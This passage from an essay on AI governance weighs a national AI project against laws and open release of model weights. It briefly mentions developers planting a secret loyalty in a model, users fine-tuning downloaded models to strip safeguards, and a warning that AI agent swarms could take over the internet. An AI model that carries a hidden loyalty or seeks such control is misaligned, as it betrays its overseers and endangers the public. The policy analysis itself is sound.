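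Competition also makes a company's own limits less reliable. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let it lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A government project could apply one set of limits to all the country's frontier work, but a law could do the same for separate companies without the state owning or running anything. Neither the project nor the law would stop a foreign competitor.

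Some atomic scientists later concluded that they had taken too many risks because they overestimated Germany's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the people who track foreign projects to be separate from the builders, who could exaggerate a threat to justify going faster. In the racing model, knowledge of rivals' progress increases the danger on average, but the model assumes that this knowledge is correct. Good intelligence could still help a leader who wrongly believed that a rival was close.

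The proposal is much weaker against abuse of power, which Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves outside its scope. The suggested models for the board are nuclear safety bodies whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Such a board might stop reckless engineers but would have a harder time stopping a president who wanted to use the AI against political opponents.

### Open release

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders test it and helps prevent a monopoly. If the developer had given the model a secret loyalty, researchers anywhere could look for it, and they would be more likely to find it if the training data and code were also public. Open release could also make competing teams less hostile to each other, because losing the race matters less when the winner shares the result.

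The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. Hastings-Woodhouse makes this point about stolen weights, and it applies equally to published ones. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, but if their weights had been published, no order could have removed them from thousands of private computers. People who download a model can also train it to ignore its safeguards, and a sect like Aum Shinrikyo could do so without anyone at an AI company noticing.

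This objection matters little for the models volunteers have trained so far, because those models are far behind the frontier. It matters much more for open-weight models from companies, which trailed the best closed models by about four months in 2026. In September, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a downloadable model could have similar abilities a few months later. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) reports that some of his critics in the industry think he exaggerates the dangers of open models, which compete with Anthropic's.

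A developer could reduce the danger of an open model by waiting to publish it until people had used stronger models long enough to learn what it might do. This would work only if the leading companies kept releasing their best models or told outsiders what they had found. Otherwise, outsiders would have much less warning.
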